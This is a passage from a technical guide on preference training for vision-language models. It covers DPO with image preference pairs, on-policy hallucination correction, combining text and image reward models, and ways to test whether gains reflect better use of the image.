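The first 111,000 examples had almost no effect, and the next 38,000 added 13 points on MM-AlignBench, though the gains might have been split differently if the examples had been added in another order. A language model made those 38,000 examples by taking existing questions about images, adding an instruction that did not depend on the picture, and adjusting the answer to match. A team could do the same with its own image questions without paying anyone to look at the images.

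The new examples' share of the training mixture may matter as much as their number. In a smaller test, Zhao and colleagues added 33,000 knowledge and inference examples to 77,000 others, and the MM-AlignBench score rose from 15.1 to 35.3. In the large mixture, adding a set more than three times that size had raised the score by 2.8. The new examples made up about 30% of the small mixture and 13% of the large one. A few thousand good image examples could therefore have more effect in a short separate stage than in a very large mixture.

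Zhao and colleagues also built preference pairs from this data for DPO. The preferred answer in each pair comes from OmniAlign-V. To get the rejected answer, a weaker VLM writes several answers at a high temperature, and a language model picks the one that strays furthest from what the question asked.

| Model before DPO | MM-AlignBench | WildVision |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT design, 7B, without OmniAlign-V | 9.5 → 11.1 | 30.4 → 35.5 |
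| LLaVA-NeXT design, 7B, with OmniAlign-V | 57.1 → 64.3 | 29.6 → 41.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.4 → 64.7 | 48.6 → 51.4 |

The team concludes that DPO helps most when the model has already trained on open-ended image answers. The first row only weakly supports this, because the same model scores 20.6 on MM-AlignBench in their SFT comparison and 9.5 here. A gain of 1.6 is uninformative when the baseline differs by 11 points between the two comparisons. They do not give the number of DPO pairs. They also do not report a hallucination benchmark, so these results support buying image data only for helpfulness.

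### Pairs that differ only in a visual fact

The two answers in a ranked pair often differ in style, length and accuracy at once. Amirloo and colleagues tested a cheaper, narrower kind of pair. They kept the better answers from 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and had GPT-4 write a worse version of each with a realistic hallucination. The hallucination score improved from 3.00 to 3.33 and LLaVA-Bench rose from 83.1 to 86.7, but MM-Vet fell from 43.2 to 38.0, so the narrower pairs reduced general ability somewhat.

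The better answers could come from a model weaker than the one being trained. In a variant with questions the model had already seen in SFT, answers from the weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a score of 88.6 on LLaVA-Bench, while answers from GPT-4V gave 86.8. The hallucination scores were almost identical.

Amirloo and colleagues then removed the outside model. They took good answers from the SFT data, cut each sentence at a random point and had the policy finish it with 99% of the image tokens hidden. The policy then relies on its language prior and makes the kind of error that training should discourage. With 5,000 such pairs, LLaVA-Bench rose from 80.9 to 86.3 and coverage from 68.1% to 75.6%, but the hallucination score stayed at about 2.7. Generating new worse answers during training raised the hallucination score to 2.99.

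Preference pairs made by editing need more care when they are used to train a reward model. Amirloo and colleagues trained one reward model on POVID, where the edited answer is the worse one, and another on RLHF-V, where it is the better one. The POVID model ranked 99% of held-out POVID pairs correctly but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. The RLHF-V model ranked 86% of RLHF-V pairs correctly but only 12% of POVID pairs. The researchers suspect that the models learned to recognise the policy's original answers instead of checking the image, which would explain results so far below chance. Training on both sets together reduced the problem, so a team that buys edited pairs should include both edits that improve answers and edits that worsen them.

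The two sides of a preference pair can also differ in the image instead of the answer, as in mDPO. The on-policy method in the next part makes such pairs by masking 30% of the pixels at random. Without them, the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER rose from 11.6% to 15.4%, and the share of answers in which it got stuck repeating itself rose from 0.6% to 15.7%. These pairs need no extra labels, because a program can make them from any image and a correct answer.

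### Pairs drawn from the model's own answers

DPO learns poorly from a better answer that the policy would almost never write. Suppose β is 1 and the policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing an expert's answer. Once training has made that answer a thousand times likelier, the factor 1 − σ(u) that scales DPO's updates has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.001. The pair then has little further effect on training, even though the policy still has only a one-in-a-million chance of writing the answer.

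Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, make this argument and propose a remedy. They call an answer on-policy if the model would write it with a reasonable probability before DPO begins. Their method has four steps:

1. The policy answers questions about images.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
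3. A short round of SFT on the corrected answers and on a set of reference answers makes both more likely under the policy.
4. DPO starts from that model, with the policy's original answers as the worse ones.

The experiments used a smaller β of 0.1, which makes the signal fade more slowly than in the example, so the measurements matter more than the arithmetic. On 200 heavily corrected answers, DPO without the SFT step barely changed the average probability of the correct text, while the full method clearly raised it.

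The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER:

| Training | Samples | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| SFT step only | 4,800 | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| DPO without the SFT step | 4,800 | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Full method | 2,400 | 15.1% | 47.8% |
| Full method | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9% |

With 2,400 samples, the full method did slightly better than RLAIF-V with 16,000, and Yang and colleagues report that it beat most earlier methods on hallucination even with 600. In the abstract, they give the improvement over RLAIF-V as 13.26%, which is the 4.6-point gap divided by the untrained model's 34.7% rate.

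The sample count slightly understates how much preference data the method uses. Each sample provides two comparisons between answers and two between images, so 4,800 samples contain about 19,000 comparisons. RLAIF-V had a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, at 38% compared with 45% for this method. The full method also lowered coverage by 3.7 points, whereas the SFT step alone removed a third of the hallucinations and slightly raised coverage. A team whose users need complete descriptions might prefer to stop after the SFT step.

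*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) tries to make the policy's own answers depend more on the image. The policy describes a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a picture from each description. A larger VLM compares each drawing with the photograph and lists the objects they share. For the desk, a laptop and a mug would appear in most of the lists, but an invented mouse should not, because it isn't in the photograph. The policy then writes new answers with the listed objects as a hint, and the larger VLM picks the best and worst of them. DPO trains on those pairs without the hint, so the policy has to rely on the photograph.

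On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 36.8% to 9.6%, compared with 13.7% for Yang and colleagues' method. On the 13B model, the two methods reached 9.2% and 9.4%. The comparison doesn't include coverage figures, so some of the drop may come from shorter answers. But the 7B model also improved on three tests of general visual ability, for example from 23.3 to 30.6 on MMVP.

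Training on hallucination pairs alone may hurt general visual performance. In the same comparison, the RLAIF-V version of LLaVA-1.5-7B had a low hallucination rate on AMBER (15.8%) but scored 42.4 on CV-Bench, a general visual benchmark, compared with 61.9 without this training.

### Combining a text reward model with an image reward model

A team that already has a good text reward model may prefer to keep it and train a separate reward model on a small number of image pairs. The simplest arrangement is to score text prompts with the first model and image prompts with the second. The two models' scores can have very different scales, so a reinforcement learning run that mixes both kinds of prompt should standardise each model's scores separately. Otherwise, the prompts with the more widely spread scores will dominate training. Wang and colleagues standardised RoVRM's rewards with the mean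 and variance of the previous 1,000 scores, and the same method would work with a separate record of scores for each reward model.

Combining both models' scores on the same image prompt is riskier. In a hypothetical example, the careful answer about the desk has standardised scores of 0.4 from the text model and 1.2 from the image model, while the answer with the invented mouse has 1.5 and −0.9. The careful answer wins by 0.80 to 0.30 with equal weights, but the answer with the mouse wins by 0.78 to 0.64 when the text model gets 70% of the weight. Any weighted sum lets fluent writing compensate for a false claim if the text weight is high enough.

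A threshold avoids this. The system first discards answers that the image model scores too low, then ranks the rest with the text model. This suits best-of-n sampling, where there are other answers to choose from. In reinforcement learning, a fixed penalty for answers below the threshold would serve the same purpose. The image model has to detect hallucinations reliably, so most of its training pairs should be about visual facts.

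### A plan for adding image pairs in steps

The evidence suggests starting with a small number of image preference pairs and budgeting separately for two kinds. For helpfulness pairs, a judge ranks two complete answers to a question about an image. For hallucination pairs, a judge who can see the image corrects the policy's own answer, and a program adds a masked copy of the image. A team following RoVRM would also make a captioned copy of each pair for the second phase of training.

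The plan begins with a reward model trained only on text and tested with best-of-8. The team then raises the total number of image pairs to 1,000, to 5,000 and to 10,000, split evenly between the two kinds at first. After each step it retrains the reward model, produces new answers and applies two rules:

- **Helpfulness:** keep buying ranked pairs if the new answers beat those from the previous step in at least 55% of 400 comparisons that have a winner. With 400 comparisons, chance alone moves the result by up to about 5 points.
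- **Hallucination:** keep buying corrected pairs if the hallucination rate on 1,000 images falls by at least 4 points and coverage falls by no more than 1. At a rate of about 25%, two standard errors of the difference come to 3.9 points.

Here is how the plan might go, with invented results:

| Image pairs | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Wins over the previous step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
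| 0 | 34% | 51% | n/a | Buy 1,000 pairs, half of each kind |
| 1,000 | 28% | 51% | 59% | Buy 4,000 more, half of each kind |
| 5,000 | 21% | 51% | 52% | Stop buying ranked pairs; buy 5,000 corrected pairs |
| 10,000 | 19% | 50% | 51% | Stop buying corrected pairs |

The team ends up with 2,500 ranked pairs and 7,500 corrected ones. With a single combined score, it might have kept collecting both kinds up to 10,000, or stopped at 5,000 while hallucination was still falling quickly.

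A step can also fail because the pairs are of the wrong kind. If the first 1,000 don't help, the team should read some before buying more, and check whether the two answers in each pair make different claims about the image or differ only in wording. It should also wait to try reinforcement learning until it has at least 5,000 pairs, and compare the result with DPO, which takes less compute, on the same pairs.

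## How to test whether text-learned preferences carried over

If a team buys image pairs until its scores stop improving, it needs to know what those scores measure. After text-only training, a VLM can score higher on image questions because it writes better, guesses better or sees better, and most benchmarks combine all three effects in one score. To separate them, the team should save a copy of the model before and after text-only training, and run every test on both copies with the same prompts and sampling settings.

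### Score text, images and hallucination separately

The test should first measure helpfulness on text prompts. If that score hasn't risen, the training failed on text and there is nothing to carry over. The test should then measure hallucination and helpfulness on open-ended image questions, with all three scores reported separately.

Averaging text and image benchmark scores can hide large differences in each. When Tu and colleagues trained a 3B model with SFT on image examples alone, it scored 55.1 on text benchmarks and 57.6 on image benchmarks, for a mean of 56.4. With SFT on text examples alone, it scored 64.9 and 47.0, for a mean of 55.9. The means alone would suggest that the choice of data hardly mattered.

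Measuring hallucination may also take more than one score. When Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on the full VLFeedback set, its scores improved on LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench, which test longer answers, but its score on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects fell from 86.4 to 81.8.

POPE is less useful for detecting small differences. Most of the team's models scored between 86 and 88, and when the researchers reviewed 100 answers marked wrong, they found the answer key incorrect or disputable in about 20.

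### Run each benchmark without the image

Many image benchmarks reward knowledge and good guesses. Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Cambrian-1*, trained VLMs with 23 different vision encoders, tested them with and without images, and compared both scores with random guessing:

| Benchmarks | Average score without the image |
|---|---|
| ScienceQA (image questions), MMMU, MathVista, AI2D | Less than 5% below the score with the image |
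| TextVQA, GQA | Nearly 40% above guessing |
| MMVP, MME Perception | Below guessing |

RealWorldQA, which Tu and colleagues name when they cite this result, isn't one of the four benchmarks that Tong and colleagues list.

A gain on any of those four says little about sight unless the team also tests without the image. A small gap can mean that the questions don't need the image, but it can also mean that the model is too weak to use it. The gap therefore has to come from the team's own model. The part of a gain that depends on the image is

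G = (a′_image − a′_blind) − (a_image − a_blind)

where a is accuracy before the text-only training and a′ is accuracy after it. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 66% with the image and from 45% to 50% without it. Then G is only 1 point, and the other 5 points came from the words. G can also understate a visual gain, because a model that guesses better leaves fewer questions for the image to decide. Repeating the comparison on questions that neither copy can answer without the image reduces this problem.

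The method of removing the image affects what the test measures. Amirloo and colleagues asked a model the colour of a jetliner that was blue and red. When they hid all the image tokens, it answered "white", a plausible guess. When they added heavy noise to the image, it replied that the jetliner was not visible. Hiding the tokens therefore tests the language prior, while adding noise also tests whether the model reports that it can't see. Hiding the tokens is fairest if the model was trained on some text-only prompts, as Tong and colleagues' models were.

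A second check is to replace each image with one from another question. A model that relies on the image should lose at least as much accuracy as it does with no image, and often more, because it now describes the wrong scene. If the swap lowers accuracy less after text-only training than before, the model probably now relies less on the image.

The test questions also need to be new to the model. In Amirloo and colleagues' experiment, about 7% of the answers still closely matched the reference answers when every image token was hidden. The researchers suspect that these answers were easy to guess or that the model had memorised them, since the questions came from its fine-tuning data.

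### Ask the same question about two images

A paired item has one question and two images with different right answers, so the same answer can't be right for both. In this invented example, photo 1 shows the desk with the closed laptop, the white mug and no mouse. Photo 2 shows a similar desk with an open laptop, a blue mug and a mouse.

| Question | Photo | Right answer | Before text-only training | After text-only training |
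|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the laptop open? | 1 | No | "No." | "No, the laptop is closed, which leaves room to write." |
| Is the laptop open? | 2 | Yes | "No." | "No, the laptop is closed, so nobody seems to be using it." |
| What colour is the mug? | 1 | White | "White." | "The mug is white and stands near the laptop." |
| What colour is the mug? | 2 | Blue | "Blue." | "The mug is blue and stands near the laptop." |
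| Is there a mouse? | 1 | No | "Yes." | "Yes, there is a mouse to the right of the laptop." |
| Is there a mouse? | 2 | Yes | "Yes." | "Yes, there is a mouse to the right of the laptop." |

Each copy gets four of the six answers right, but answers only the mug question correctly for both photos. The newer answers are more detailed and friendlier, so a judge who can't see the photos would probably rate them higher. The extra detail also makes the false answer about the mouse more convincing.

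The team should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Suppose a model uses the image to answer a share k of yes-or-no pairs correctly and gives the same answer to both images in the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2 on single questions but k on pairs, so 70% on single questions corresponds to only 40% on pairs. Guessing at random on each question would get 25% of the pairs right, and a model that always ignored the image would get none.

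This probably explains why models without images did worse than guessing on MMVP and MME Perception. MMVP gives credit only when the model is right about both images in a pair. MME has two questions per image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and gives extra credit for getting both right. Before instruction tuning, Tu and colleagues' models answered either "yes" to every MME question or "no" to every one, and scored 700 out of 2,800. Random guessing would average about 1,050.

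A team can build its own pairs from photographs with labelled objects. Tong and colleagues used such labels to write CV-Bench, which has 2,638 questions about position, number and distance. They checked every question by hand, made the wrong answer options close to the right number, and included questions where the right count was zero. A team could use the same labels to find two photographs of kitchens, one with three chairs and one with four, and ask the same counting question about both.

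Image generators can also supply test pairs. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to train a VLM on its own mistakes. A language model describes the scene that a wrong answer implied, and the generator draws it. A person should check that each test picture shows the intended difference, and the test pictures should come from a different source than the training pairs. With 300 pairs and an accuracy near 40%, the standard error is 2.8 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points isn't convincing.

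### Read the hallucination rate with coverage and length

In the RoVRM experiments, reinforcement learning lowered coverage on AMBER along with the hallucination rate. Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop came from saying less. Their rate appears to be the share of answers with at least one invented object. If every mentioned object is equally likely to be invented, and coverage falls in proportion to the number of mentions, a model that only said less would have the rate

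h′ = 1 − (1 − h)^(c′/c)

where h is the old rate and c and c′ are coverage before and after. With the text-first reward model, the 7B model's rate fell from 37.1% to 23.4% and its coverage from 50.3% to 48.2%. That makes h′ 35.9%, so saying less accounts for about 1.2 of the 13.7 points. The 13B model trained with the image-only reward model is a different case. Its rate fell from 37.2% to 23.2%, but its coverage fell from 50.6% to 41.1%. The formula gives 31.5%, so about 5.7 of those 14 points, or two fifths, could come from mentioning fewer objects.

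This estimate may be too low, since models tend to hallucinate more in longer captions and a shorter answer may drop the least reliable claims first. Liu and colleagues add that in a description, leaving an object out can mislead a reader as much as inventing one. They combine both errors in one score, where h is now the share of mentioned objects that are invented:

F1 = 2(1 − h)c / ((1 − h) + c)

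The table shows their results on AMBER for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column adds up the changes in accuracy on four general image benchmarks.

| Training | Invented objects | Coverage | F1 | General accuracy, total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 50.0% | 65.0 | n/a |
| Yang and colleagues' on-policy DPO | 2.4% | 45.2% | 61.8 | −11.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.1% | 49.8% | 65.8 | −6.7 |
| OViP | 4.0% | 51.1% | 66.7 | +0.9 |

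The on-policy method invented the fewest objects but had the lowest F1. Liu and colleagues were promoting OViP and chose the combined score, but coverage and general accuracy support the same conclusion. Their 7.1% for the untrained model isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 37.1%, because the two papers evidently use different measures. They list GPT-4V at 4.6% and 30.7%, respectively, with the same coverage of 67.1%.

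The test should also control for answer length. The team should report the median length before and after training, then ask both versions of the model for descriptions of about 60 words and score those. If the difference in hallucination disappears, the training mostly taught the model to write less. Comparing answers of similar length also helps keep judges' known preference for long, fluent answers from skewing the helpfulness scores.

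### Find out whether the judge sees the image

A judge that sees only a written description of the image can miss a false claim or penalize a true one. In LLaVA-Bench's original design, GPT-4 receives a detailed description of the image and compares the model's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote from the same description. Scores are relative to that reference, so they can exceed 100.

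MMHal-Bench's GPT-4 judge also works from text alone. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed its scores by hand while comparing two models and disagreed with the judge in 21 of 96 cases. In one, the human-written reference answer said the photograph showed four people. The model answered that there were four, "a man, a woman, and two children", and the judge marked the extra detail as a hallucination. In another, the model described a side view of a backpack that the photograph didn't show, and the judge missed the error.

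They then gave GPT-4o the images and kept the questions, the instructions and the scoring the same:

| Training of LLaVA-1.6-7B | Score without the image | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 pairs | 2.96 | 2.99 |
| POVID, 17,000 pairs | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 pairs | 3.15 | 3.26 |

A judge that was not shown the image found no improvement from VLFeedback, while one that was shown it found a gain of 0.24. The gain from RLHF-V grew from 0.20 to 0.51. The two judges were also different models, which may explain part of the difference, but the researchers found that the new scores agreed better with human judgment.

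Newer evaluations use different judges. Following Amirloo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for MMHal-Bench. WildVision-Bench and MM-AlignBench also use GPT-4o, while MoHoBench gives its o3-mini judge a caption. A judge that accepts images helps only if the scoring script sends them, so the team should check that it does. AMBER's descriptive part needs no judge model, so it is a good cross-check, although it covers only objects.

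A team can test the judge by having a language model add hallucinations to 100 correct answers, as GPT-4 did for Amirloo and colleagues' training pairs, and counting how often the judge lowers the score. The errors should be impossible to spot without the image, such as a changed colour or number. People who can see the images should also rate a sample of the model's real answers, so that the team can compare their ratings with the judge's. If the judge fails either check, the team has to repeat the earlier helpfulness and hallucination scoring with a better judge.

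### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text helpfulness does not rise | Weak text pairs, or too little training | Fix the text training before testing images |
| Text helpfulness rises, image helpfulness does not | The model has learned a separate style for image prompts | Train on images after text instead of mixing them; add ranked image pairs |
| Image scores rise equally with and without the image | Better knowledge or guessing | Report a language gain; use paired images to measure sight |
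| Ratings rise, accuracy on paired images does not | A gain in style only | Add pairs whose answers differ in one visual fact, or pairs with the same answer and two images |
| Accuracy on paired images falls | A stronger language prior | Reduce the text training; add image pairs on the failing questions |
| Hallucination, coverage and length all fall | The model says less | Include coverage when choosing the final model; mark incomplete answers as worse |
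| Hallucination rises in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-n sampling | The reward model misses false claims about images | Stop, retrain the reward model on image pairs, and use best-of-n in the meantime |
| Refusals rise equally for clear and blurred images | General caution | Add pairs in which the same question has an answer in one image and none in the other |
| The judge's scores rise, but people who see the images find more errors | The judge lacks the image or ignores it | Send the image and have the judge check one claim at a time |
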